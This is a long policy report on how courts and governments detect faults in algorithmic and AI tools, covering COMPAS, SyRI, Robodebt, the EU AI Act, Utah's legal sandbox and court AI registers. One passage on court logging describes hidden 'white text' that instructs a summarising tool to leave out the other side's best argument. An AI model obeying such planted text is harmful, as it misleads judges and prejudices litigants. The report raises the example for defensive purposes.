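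Enforcing the limits depends heavily on what judges report about their own reasoning. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this. He may have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them. In the war crimes experiment, none of the judges mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed them.

The justices also had trouble finding out how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers about it and got few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief, and Abrahamson wanted to accept it, writing that "the court needed all the help it could get," but the court refused.

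Part of one warning the justices required was already out of date for newly assessed defendants when it was issued. COMPAS turns a raw total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing the person with a reference group. A total higher than 75% of a national group might score 8, but the same total might be higher than only 65% of a Wisconsin group and score 7. The justices told judges that COMPAS used a national group. But nearly six months earlier, on 25 January 2016, the state had switched new assessments to Wisconsin groups, the largest built from 76,776 assessments, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016). The switch didn't apply to people already assessed, so the warning was probably right for Loomis. It was also still true that nobody had completed a study of how well the scores predicted reoffending in Wisconsin. The department's memo calls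 the new groups a perfect example of a feedback loop, but the state's highest court doesn't seem to have known about them.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender informed defence lawyers of the ruling's limits on using COMPAS in *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), while equivant, the company behind COMPAS, presented the case as approval of the tool in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*. A student thesis, Loudermilk Bhatia's *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (2024), found that risk levels in Wisconsin may not correspond to the length of sentences. This would be consistent with judges obeying the limits or with judges never having paid the scores much attention, as in the bail trials.

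### How a lost case helped to change the law in Idaho

Idaho's legislature later gave some defendants the access that Loomis had lacked. In *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, Greg Chaney (2019), a member of Idaho's House of Representatives, says that an article by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler about trade secrets in criminal cases helped prompt his bill. The article described the case of Martell Chubbs, in which a California appeals court let a developer withhold the source code of forensic software used against him. Chaney doesn't mention Loomis.

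Idaho's bill at first required proof that a pretrial risk assessment tool was free of bias. Users of the tools objected that nobody could prove this, and Chaney, who didn't want to abolish the tools, dropped the requirement. The rest of the bill passed with only two votes against it. The Idaho Code's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019) allows the public to inspect and test the data and records behind a tool, and defendants to review every calculation behind their own score. Developers can't block this by claiming trade secrecy. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes the law as the first state law of its kind.

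John Arnold, whose foundation funded the Public Safety Assessment, supported the bill, though Chaney had expected developers to fight it. The only opposition Chaney reports came from Idaho's criminal defence lawyers, who pointed to an agreement with the state's Supreme Court on a wider package for the following year. The law covers only pretrial tools, so it wouldn't have helped someone in Loomis's position at sentencing.

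### A secret model in the Netherlands

The Hague District Court (2020) treated secrecy very differently in a case about SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked records from tax, benefits, immigration and other agencies to find people who might be committing fraud. SyRI could use 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. If someone's data scored above a threshold, an analyst checked the result, and the system could then produce a "risk report" that the authorities kept for up to two years.

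The government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette, but it had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or had a risk report on them. People could ask to see the register of reports, but few would think to ask. The government also kept the risk indicators secret, even from the judges, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree. The judges said they couldn't check this, and that it was hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report.

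A Dutch court held in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and therefore had no binding effect. The main difference from the Wisconsin case was that the Dutch government had to justify its intrusion into people's lives, whereas Loomis had to show that a secret score had made his sentence unfair. The government couldn't justify the intrusion while hiding the model.

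The ruling removed the legal basis for the whole system, but it revealed little about how well SyRI worked. The judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and the government had used it only in "problem" districts. Without seeing the model's indicators, the judges couldn't tell whether it had made those links. Lawmakers learned that they needed better safeguards, but not which indicators, if any, were wrong.

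The government did not appeal. But the judges had left in place a separate provision that lets agencies pool data to fight fraud, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* later reported that SyRI had resurfaced despite the ban. A newer data-sharing law took effect in March 2025. It covers four partnerships that deal with matters such as organised crime and money laundering, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), so it isn't a direct replacement for SyRI. The Dutch news site Computable reports that people receive a notice when the partnerships exchange their data, which the SyRI legislation didn't require. The notice requirement has exceptions, and the trade union FNV, which had joined the case against SyRI, also opposed this law.

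### Explanations and trade secrets in the European Union

A court can also examine a secret without disclosing it to the challenger. The EU Court of Justice took this approach in a case involving an Austrian customer. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another Austrian court asked the EU court what the company had to tell her.

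In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help. In an invented example, a lender might say that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

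She could then show that she had lived there for five. But she couldn't learn from the explanation whether length of residence predicts unpaid bills, or whether the lender had described its system truthfully. The judges partly dealt with this problem by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Neither Loomis nor the justices in his case saw the weights.

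The ruling also affects national law. Austria had a provision that generally denied people access if it would endanger a trade secret, which datenschutz notizen identifies as section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act. The EU judges held that a country can't exclude access as a rule, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. The ruling matters well beyond the €10 phone contract that led to it, but a customer had to pursue the dispute through several courts to get it.

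### Why winning didn't stop Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a government can keep running a scheme after losing many individual challenges to it. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the government spread the yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights.

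Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would average her A$26,000 income over the whole year, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She would then receive a demand to repay benefits to which she had been entitled. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from years earlier.

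People who appealed could win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held in several cases that averaging a person's income couldn't prove a debt. But the tribunal heard such cases in private and didn't publish its first-level decisions, and a win bound the government only in that person's case. The department could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which did publish its decisions, but it didn't, and it continued averaging other people's incomes.

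In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a public body that provides free legal help, took the issue to the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The government wiped her debt before the court could rule on the scheme. The lawyers then brought a second case, for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid and stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

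The people who won early challenges had an explanation, an independent tribunal and a personal remedy. Their wins didn't change the scheme, because nobody with power over it treated them as a reason to act.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people it is doing so. Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation from that organisation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers some cases that the GDPR may not, because it applies even when an official makes the final decision. A litigant could use it to ask a court about a high-risk tool that had helped a judge apply the law.

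Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces it. The complainant needn't have suffered harm. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision.

Individuals can rarely get the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system. Under Article 77, as passed in 2024, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand these documents if they need them for their work. If the documents don't show whether somebody has violated fundamental rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that these bodies request documents through the market surveillance authority, which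 could slow their access. Article 77 will probably achieve little before December 2027 in any case, because most of the duties to produce such documents don't apply until then.

Together the three articles could give a person an explanation and give a public body the means to test the system. But none of them reverses a decision, so the woman with the reduced housing payment would still need an ordinary appeal to get her money back. The Act also excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging.

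### Whether lawsuits are a reliable source of feedback

Lawsuits have some advantages over other ways of reporting faults. The person suing wants to find the mistake, the court can demand evidence, and the loser has to comply. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) reports that the Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had both raised major objections to SyRI, but the government went ahead anyway. Unlike that advice, the court's judgment was binding on the government.

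Lawsuits are much less useful for finding out how often a system goes wrong. Suppose software wrongly cuts benefit payments to 1,000 people. Of these, 600 learn that software was involved, 60 complain, 30 get their money back privately, and one takes a case as far as a published judgment. A policymaker who counts judgments sees one error. If a free legal clinic opens the next year, there may be five judgments although the software hasn't changed. People who are overpaid have no reason to complain, and people rarely sue over small sums, so a mistake that costs 100,000 people A$200 each may attract less attention than one that costs a single company A$1 million.

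Class actions help people with small losses by letting them share the cost of a lawyer. In Australia, one recovered money for people who could never have sued alone. The government had already abandoned averaging by then, so the class action compensated people for the scheme but did not end it. Class actions also tend to settle, and a settlement may not establish who was at fault.

Settlements distort the public record in another way. An agency that expects to lose can avoid a ruling by settling with the challenger, as the Australian government did when it wiped Masterton's debt. If it settles its ten weakest cases and fights its ten strongest, the published judgments will make its program look much better than it is. Publishing tribunal decisions removes part of this advantage, though private settlements remain hidden. Australia replaced its tribunal in October 2024, and the new one must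 publish decisions that have significant implications for the law or for government administration.

Lawyers choose a test case because it raises a wider question. If an organisation brings the case, the government may be unable to end it by clearing one person's file. In the Dutch case over the SyRI algorithm, judges in The Hague ruled the claims of the two individuals inadmissible but accepted those of several campaign groups, so the government didn't have that option. Human Rights Pulse's *Dutch court finds SyRI algorithm violates human rights norms in landmark case* quotes Nani Jansen Reventlow, director of the Digital Freedom Fund, who calls SyRI a good example of effective strategic litigation. Such a case is harder to bring in American federal courts, which generally require a claimant who has suffered a concrete harm.

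Public defenders could detect patterns of error that a single client can't. Suppose an office compares the COMPAS answers of 400 clients with their court records and finds that 40 of the reports list too many returns to custody. The office would recognize a fault in how staff fill in the form, where each client would see only a clerical slip. It could report the fault without knowing any of the tool's secret weights. Overworked defenders may not have time for this, and their clients aren't a random sample of defendants. Defenders' findings could still correct an imbalance in the courts' own records, which show mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions.

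These methods help lawsuits expose an unlawful rule that applies to everyone, such as averaging or a secret risk model, but they work slowly. SyRI's legislation was in force for six years before the judgment. Robodebt continued for more than two years after Carney's first decisions, even though the Australian department had them on file. If an agency had to report every lost challenge to the people who run the system, and record what they changed in response, it could learn of a faulty rule long before a class action reached court.

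## Supervised trials of legal AI before general use

A lawsuit can expose a faulty system only after it has harmed someone. A regulator can try to find faults earlier by letting a company offer a new service on a small scale and watching the results.

A regulatory sandbox gives a company limited permission to offer a service under a regulator's supervision, in exchange for data. In legal services, the permission usually exempts the company from a ban. In most American states, only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to another person's circumstances, and people who aren't lawyers can't own a share of a law firm. A company whose software tells tenants whether they can recover a deposit may therefore be breaking the law, even if its answers are good. Inside a sandbox, the company can offer those answers openly, and the regulator can find out whether they harm customers.

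A court's internal pilot is simpler because the court tries a tool on its own staff and cases, as the English judiciary does, and needs no exemption. A scientific trial, like the one in Dane County, adds a comparison group, which sandboxes usually lack. If 2% of a sandbox's customers get a bad result, the regulator can't tell whether they would have done better with a lawyer or worse with no help.

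### How Utah's sandbox works

Utah's Supreme Court opened the first American sandbox for legal services in August 2020. The research institute IAALS has described how the sandbox worked up to February 2025. IAALS isn't a neutral evaluator, because it designed the model that the court largely followed, but its reports openly disclose the gaps in the data.

To enter, a company describes its service, its ownership and the risks to customers, and its owners and financial backers undergo background and credit checks. A volunteer committee makes a recommendation, and the court decides. As of June 2024, the court had never refused a company the committee recommended.

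The court then supervises each company according to how closely lawyers are involved:

| Level | Who provides the service | Reports | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lawyers, in a business that non-lawyers partly own, manage or share fees with | Every three months | None |
| Moderate | Software or non-lawyers, with a Utah lawyer overseeing quality | Monthly | If the court asks for one |
| High | Software or non-lawyers, with little or no involvement by a lawyer | Monthly | After 20 to 30 finished cases, plus an assessment before launch |

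The court first called these "risk" levels but renamed them "innovation" levels because "risk" sounded negative. The levels still reflect the presumed danger to customers.

For every service, the company reports what the customer wanted and received, the price, the legal outcome and any complaint. In an audit, two Utah lawyers who know the area of law separately review 20 of the company's files, with the customers' names removed.

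The sandbox recognises three kinds of harm: a wrong or unsuitable legal result, a failure to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of an unnecessary or unsuitable service. When a customer complains of one of these, the sandbox's office puts the company on "watch" while it investigates. If harm seems probable, the company gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem. If the office confirms the harm, the company may get another chance, or the court may suspend or expel it. A company that sends its data 15 days late also risks suspension.

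The Utah Supreme Court originally planned to give permanent licences to services that proved safe in its sandbox, but by February 2025 it had created no way to get one. After a year of satisfactory progress and a minimum number of completed services, a company can obtain an annual licence and report less often, but it stays in the sandbox. While the programme runs, companies can leave only by withdrawing or being expelled. By January 2024, six had withdrawn after authorisation and the court had suspended or terminated two, according to Austin Lawyer's *Bending the Rules*. The court has set the programme to expire in August 2027 unless it decides otherwise.

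The court has also narrowed the sandbox's scope. From March 2023, new applicants had to show they would reach people the legal market served poorly. The ABA Journal reported that in September 2024 the court specified that those people must be in Utah and excluded for-profit businesses that mainly handle immigration matters. One reason was that low-level companies, where lawyers do the legal work, were taking up too much of the office's time.

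### What Utah learned about AI

*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) counts 105 applications, 51 authorised companies and 76,216 services by January 2024. Of the 51 companies, 37 were at the low level. The court authorised only one high-level company, which withdrew without serving anyone, so the sandbox never tested what happens when software gives legal help without a lawyer.

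The figures don't show how many services involved software, because one category combines lawyers and their employees with programs that fill in documents, and the other combines human non-lawyers with other software. A working group's draft report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) identifies only three authorised companies with software-based services: 1Law, which handles personal injury and other matters; Superlegal, which reviews contracts; and Rasa Legal, which helps people clear criminal records. Rasa Legal has since left.

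The working group concludes that the sandbox was "ahead of its time". In 2020 legal software mostly assembled documents and automated routine tasks. When capable language models arrived, people started asking them for legal help directly, and the companies that made them didn't apply to Utah for permission. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *Legal Tech/AI and Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2025), the sandbox's director said that its creators had technology in mind but hadn't thought of it as AI.

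The sandbox has received few complaints. By January 2024 customers had made 14, of which nine concerned one of the three recognised harms, or about one harm-related complaint per 8,500 services. But the court had already counted 14 complaints by March 2023, when companies had provided just over 40,000 services. Either nobody complained about the next 35,000 or so, or one of the counts is wrong. Cornett and colleagues repeat an official rate of one complaint per 4,011 services, which would mean 19 complaints.

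Even a correct count of complaints would be a poor measure of harm. A customer who loses a right through ignorance doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* also states that the office won't help customers resolve their complaints, which gives them less reason to fill it in. The sandbox has no data on what share of harmed customers complain. If one in 100 did, nine complaints would mean that about 1% of services caused harm, but if only one in 1,000 did, the figure would be about 12%.

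Audits don't depend on customers noticing a mistake, but the office had completed only three by January 2024. The auditors found no substantial harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. At 20 files per audit, they would have read 60. If 5% of all services were harmful and the files were a random sample, the chance of finding no harmful service in 60 files would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. So the audits are fairly good evidence against a harm rate much above 5%, at least for those three companies, but 60 files are too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one in 10,000.

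The court has replied to some of these criticisms. In its March 2023 letter to the state bar, it pointed out that it doesn't rely on complaints alone, because analysts also search the companies' monthly data for poor outcomes and excessive prices. When critics called the complaints system too passive, the court required companies to survey every client. Clients say how likely they are to recommend the service and answer an open question. The suggested wording, "How did you benefit from using this legal service?", assumes that they did benefit. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to legal quality. A client may be happy with a badly drafted will, and the family may discover the mistake only after the client's death.

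The court's better argument is that a regulator should compare a new service with the help people can already get. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, a tool that is sometimes wrong may be much better than nothing. But the sandbox collected no data on people who got no help, and the working group notes that nobody systematically records the harm done by ordinary lawyers either. The court could have collected some of the missing data by mixing files from ordinary law firms into the audits without telling the auditors which were which.

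### An AI law firm in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, its first firm to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. It operates as a regulated law firm under the ordinary rules rather than in a sandbox, with closer supervision at the start.

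Before approving Garfield, the SRA asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system can't suggest case law, which removes the most obvious way it could invent a case. According to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*, Garfield also says it doesn't advise on whether a claim is likely to succeed. The firm takes each step only after the client has approved it.

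The client's approval is a weak check on legal errors. A builder who is owed £4,000 can confirm the amount and the date of the invoice, but may not notice that a letter demands the wrong rate of interest. The firm's lawyers have to catch such mistakes. The SRA requires supervision and monitoring, with greater oversight of claims during the launch phase, but its announcement doesn't specify how many claims a solicitor must read after that.

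It is much clearer who answers for mistakes. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. A client who loses money therefore knows which firm to pursue. The chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales called the approval a milestone but stressed that safeguards are essential and that solicitors remain accountable, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025).

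The SRA defends the approval as a way to improve access to legal help, which many people and small businesses struggle to get. It promises to monitor the firm closely, but doesn't say in its announcement what it will measure or whether it will publish the results. Other regulators could learn a lot from a few simple figures, such as how many claims the solicitors had to correct.

### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

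Article 57 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires every EU country to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. A provider agrees a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system for a limited time before putting it on the market. The authority gives guidance and can stop the testing if it finds serious risks that cannot be adequately reduced.

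Unlike Utah's sandbox, which lifts a ban, the European version mainly helps a provider learn how to comply. A company developing a drafting tool for judges, for instance, could use it to work out how a judge should be able to override the draft. The company remains liable for any damage to other people, but the authorities won't fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith.

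At the end of a trial, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons, which the provider can use as evidence that it complies. The public can see this report only if both the provider and the authority agree. The authorities must also publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents and lessons. If these contain enough detail about individual systems, they could help a court in another country decide whether to buy a similar tool.

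### From a successful trial to general use

A successful trial can be a poor guide to what happens later, partly because it may be too small to reveal rare mistakes. If a legal chatbot made a disastrous mistake for one customer in 5,000, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the 500 customers in a trial would experience one. Among a million users, about 200 would. Utah's director also noted that a state with 1% of the American population may be too small a market to show how a service would work elsewhere.

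Companies also volunteer for these trials, and those willing to hand over data and submit to audits are probably more careful than average. SixFifty, a legal software company, applied to Utah's sandbox early on but operates entirely outside it, relying on disclaimers to reduce its legal risk. Regulators therefore know least about the companies that stay outside. Extra supervision can also make early results look better. If solicitors check more of Garfield's claims in its first months, the error rate from those months won't show how well the firm works with fewer checks.

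Software can also change after approval. If auditors read a company's files in March and it switches to a new language model in June, they will have learned little about the advice customers get in July. A newer model may weigh the same case differently, as Posner and Saran found. A regulator could require a company to run a fixed set of test cases after each major update and report any answers that changed.

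The SRA's approach partly deals with updates, because the named solicitors are responsible for whatever the system produces, whichever model it uses. That gives them a good reason to test a new version but doesn't guarantee that they will find its mistakes. Utah's separate AI policy office, part of the state's executive branch, requires companies to send monthly reports on performance, safety and adverse events after launch, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The office has five staff, including a machine-learning specialist, and had taken on only three companies since May 2024. The legal sandbox usually had two staff overseeing dozens of companies, and no technology experts.

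The working group advises other states to design their data collection before they start, hire enough staff and bring in technical experts. For Utah, it instead recommends a draft, not yet adopted by the court, that would exempt legal software from the ban on unauthorised practice if the software displays clear notices that it isn't a lawyer, that what users tell it isn't confidential, and that it can make mistakes. The group doesn't want to keep the sandbox going just in case fully autonomous legal services appear. If such a service applies for a licence, the group suggests that the court work with the AI policy office.

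The proposal reflects the fact that people already use chatbots for legal help and that states rarely prosecute anyone for it. But the draft rule doesn't require companies to report outcomes, undergo audits or tell customers where to complain. Customers could still sue, though the group doubts that many could afford to. Colorado has kept more oversight. For three years it won't prosecute legal technology companies that meet certain conditions, including supervision or quality control by a lawyer, but this policy excludes cases about custody, safety or imprisonment. If Utah adopts the draft as written, it will allow far more legal AI than its sandbox did and collect less information about mistakes.

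## Monitoring AI in courts once it is in use

Monitoring means checking a system for as long as people use it, so that somebody notices new faults before an appeal or a lawsuit exposes them. A court may use the same software for ten years, while a pilot may last one. Over those ten years the developer updates the software, the law changes, and staff find uses for it that nobody tested.

### What a court needs to record

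A court first needs a register of its AI systems that lists each one's version, purpose, supplier and the person in charge of it. Suppose a supplier admits that version 4.2 of its transcription program drops the word "not" when two people speak at once. With a register, an administrator can find the affected courtrooms in minutes instead of asking every courthouse, where staff may not know which version they have.

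For each use of an AI system, a log records who ran it, when, on which documents, and what it produced. Courts in the Indian state of Kerala must also record how a person verified the output, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, a comparison of court rules on AI. Logs are most valuable for finding faults that nobody could have seen at the time. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges in England and Wales about "white text", which is hidden in a document by making it white on a white background. A litigant could use it to instruct a summarising tool to leave out the other side's best argument, and the judge would see what looked like an ordinary summary. If the log kept each file with its summary, the court could later search its other cases for the same trick.

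Recording when judges override an AI tool is useful only if their reasons are recorded too. If judges changed 40 of the tool's drafts last month, a court can't tell from the number alone whether the tool is bad or the judges are careful. If judges gave "wrong date" as the reason for 25 of those changes, the tool probably misreads dates. Asking for reasons only when judges disagree with the tool could nudge them towards agreement, so a court could ask for a one-click reason either way.

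Anyone who notices a mistake can send an error report, including a litigant who never uses the software. Most people who notice a mistake probably correct it without reporting it, so a court also needs periodic audits to estimate how many errors go unreported. Suppose a court produces 1,000 AI drafts in a year and staff report errors in 20 of them. Auditors reread 200 drafts, chosen at random, and find errors in 10, four of which staff had already reported. This suggests that about 50 of the 1,000 drafts contain errors and that staff report about 40% of them. Ten errors is a small sample, so the true reporting rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

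Even a rough figure helps the court interpret later changes in the number of reports. If reports double the following year but the audit finds the same error rate, staff have become better at reporting and the tool hasn't become worse. An administrator who looked only at the reports would conclude that the tool was making more errors.

Finally, a body with the power to suspend a system has to respond to what monitoring finds, and it needs a deadline for doing so. It should also have a duty to tell each person who sends a report what happened to it, because a clerk who hears nothing back is unlikely to send another.

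### How a report travels under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, as passed in 2024, divides monitoring between the court, the system's provider and a regulator. Under Article 26, a court that uses a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, pass relevant information to the provider, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the court has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. For courts' systems, this authority will usually be the national data protection authority, which may not interfere with judges' decisions.

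Article 72 separately requires the provider to carry out "post-market monitoring". The provider must plan how it will collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, without waiting for customers to complain, and use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. In a court, breaches of fundamental rights law are the most likely. A court that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. The provider must report the incident to the authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or probably did, and within 15 days at the latest. The limit is 10 days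 for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

In a hypothetical case from February 2028, an employment court uses a program that drafts judgments from the case file. A clerk notices that a draft rejects a pregnancy discrimination claim as late, although the claimant filed it on the last permitted day. The program had counted the time limit from the date on her dismissal letter instead of the day she received it. The clerk sends the court's AI officer a short report with the case number, the program's version, the incorrect sentence and the page of the file that contradicts it.

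The officer searches the logs and finds that the fault began with an update in January. Since then the program has drafted 140 judgments and made this mistake in six. Judges corrected four of those six drafts and signed the other two. By 1 March the officer knows that two people have lost discrimination claims because of the fault. The court stops using the program and informs the provider and the authority that day.

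The provider reproduces the fault and has until 16 March to report it, because the 15 days run from when either the provider or the court became aware of the incident. If the court had waited until 10 March to contact the provider, the provider would have had six days left. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. The provider corrects the program and runs all 140 files through the new version to check whether the fault is gone.

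The two claimants still have judgments against them. Neither the provider nor the authority can reopen a case, and none of these three articles requires anyone to tell the claimants what happened. They would need to learn of the fault and then appeal.

The provider might also deny that a serious incident took place, since a judge and not the program dismissed the claims. This is a weak excuse because the Act's definition covers incidents that lead to a breach "directly or indirectly", but a provider could argue about it for much of its 15 days. The four corrected drafts harmed nobody, so they aren't serious incidents, and the authority would hear of them only if the court recognised that they revealed a risk. If judges had quietly corrected all six, the regulator might never have learned of the fault. If the clerk had first noticed it in September, a court that deleted its logs after six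 months could no longer have traced the judgments from January and February.

The rules for high-risk systems in courts don't apply until December 2027, so no court has yet had to send a report along this chain and there are no results to judge it by.

### Brazil's register

Elsewhere, judiciaries have set up bodies of their own to watch over AI. Three of them differ a good deal in what they hear and what outsiders can learn from them:

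| | Brazil | US federal courts | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | National AI committee | AI task force | AI steering group |
| Who sits on it | Judges, court staff, prosecutors, public defenders, lawyers and academics | 24 members, drawn from judges, court executives, and technology and chambers staff | The lead judge for AI is the chair |
| What it receives | Risk classifications, records of banned tools and requests for audits | Issues that may need a policy | Proposals for new tools, and concerns about existing ones |
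| What the public should get | Regular reports on systems' impact and performance | No regular report in its stated task | No regular report announced |

Brazil has the most detailed rules. Under the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025*, each court classifies the risk of its own systems and publishes the result on Sinapses, a national platform for storing, testing and auditing courts' AI models. High-risk systems need regular audits and continuous monitoring. The council's AI committee can change a court's classification or order an impact assessment, and it must review the list of high-risk uses at least once a year. A court that finds discriminatory bias in a system must correct, suspend or scrap it.

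If there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the resolution also lets the bar, the prosecution service and certain other outside bodies see the system's impact assessment and ask the committee to consider an audit. A defence lawyer who suspects a pattern of violations could therefore go through the bar instead of waiting for a test case.

Some uses are banned, including tools that predict reoffending to justify a judge's decision, as American judges have done with COMPAS. If a court's tool comes to be used in a banned way, the court must shut it down and record the reasons in Sinapses so that the committee can prevent similar cases elsewhere. This rule makes the first three steps of a feedback loop a legal requirement: the court records the problem, the committee learns of it, and the court shuts the tool down.

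The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) appointed the committee in August 2025, five months after the resolution, through *Portaria nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025). The CNJ also made it responsible for setting how often audits take place and writing standard methods for them, so that every system is audited before launch and periodically afterwards, "whenever possible". That qualifier gives an overstretched court plenty of room to forgo audits. In March 2026 the CNJ (2026) revised the committee's membership rules.

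The minutes in the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025) show that by November 2025 the committee had realised that few courts were using Sinapses. It sent courts a survey and gave them ten days to answer. The results, in the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), show that much of the monitoring was required but not carried out. Sinapses held 55 projects, but most projects weren't in it or had no plans to join. Most courts had not checked whether they complied with the resolution or were still adapting to it. The survey found that 28% of courts had no automatic log of AI use in judicial decisions, and 23% didn't log it specifically. If those two groups don't overlap, only about half of the courts had the log the rules require.

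Another 20% of the answers on licensing concerned personal accounts, free or paid. Itabira Online reports that the resolution lets judges buy their own chatbot subscription if their court doesn't offer one. But a court's systems can't log what a judge types into a private account, so the exception leaves some of the riskiest use unmonitored.

Most projects also lacked defined indicators of performance or impact, which may help to explain why courts had discontinued only one.

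In response, the committee planned a new platform, Sinapses 2.0. The old platform suits models that courts build themselves, but many courts now use commercial models such as Gemini and GPT, which they can't upload to a public platform. This probably explains part of the low registration. The new version would hold information about every system, including those courts buy, and about how each court governs AI. Courts would update it continuously instead of answering occasional surveys. By December 2025, the project had a technical team and a budget.

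Among the three bodies, this is the clearest published example of a report leading to a response. The committee asked courts what was going wrong, and within weeks it had a plan to rebuild the register. But the fault was in the register, not in an AI tool, and a plan alone doesn't correct it. No published result shows that an error report led a Brazilian court to fix or suspend a system, or that more courts have registered because of the new platform.

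### The American task force

The American task force began work in early 2025 to recommend policies to the Judicial Conference, the federal judges' national policy-making body, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Annual Report 2025*. By September 2026 it had identified more than 60 issues, from information security to probation and the work of public defenders, and had prepared 30 recommendations. Its chair, the appeals judge Sidney Thomas, gave these figures after a Conference meeting, InternetUA reports. InternetUA describes only one of the 30, the interim guidance of July 2025. The task force expects to present more recommendations within a year for the Conference to consider.

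Its stated task doesn't include keeping a register, receiving error reports or auditing tools. The nearest thing to a reporting channel is an idea the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts mentioned to the Senate in October 2025 for a website where courts could share their local rules and uses of AI. The Office hoped courts would use it to share "thoughtful uses", so a court that had a bad experience might not think to post it there.

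Different rules in different chambers would make honest reporting even harder. Roughly a third of federal judges in the random-sample survey permit AI use in their chambers, and about a fifth formally prohibit it. The researchers found "no dominant model yet emerging", according to Thomsen, in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. A law clerk who used a chatbot where AI is prohibited could not report a mistake without admitting to breaking the rules. A national reporting channel might need to promise confidentiality. Otherwise, most reports would come from chambers that are already open about AI.

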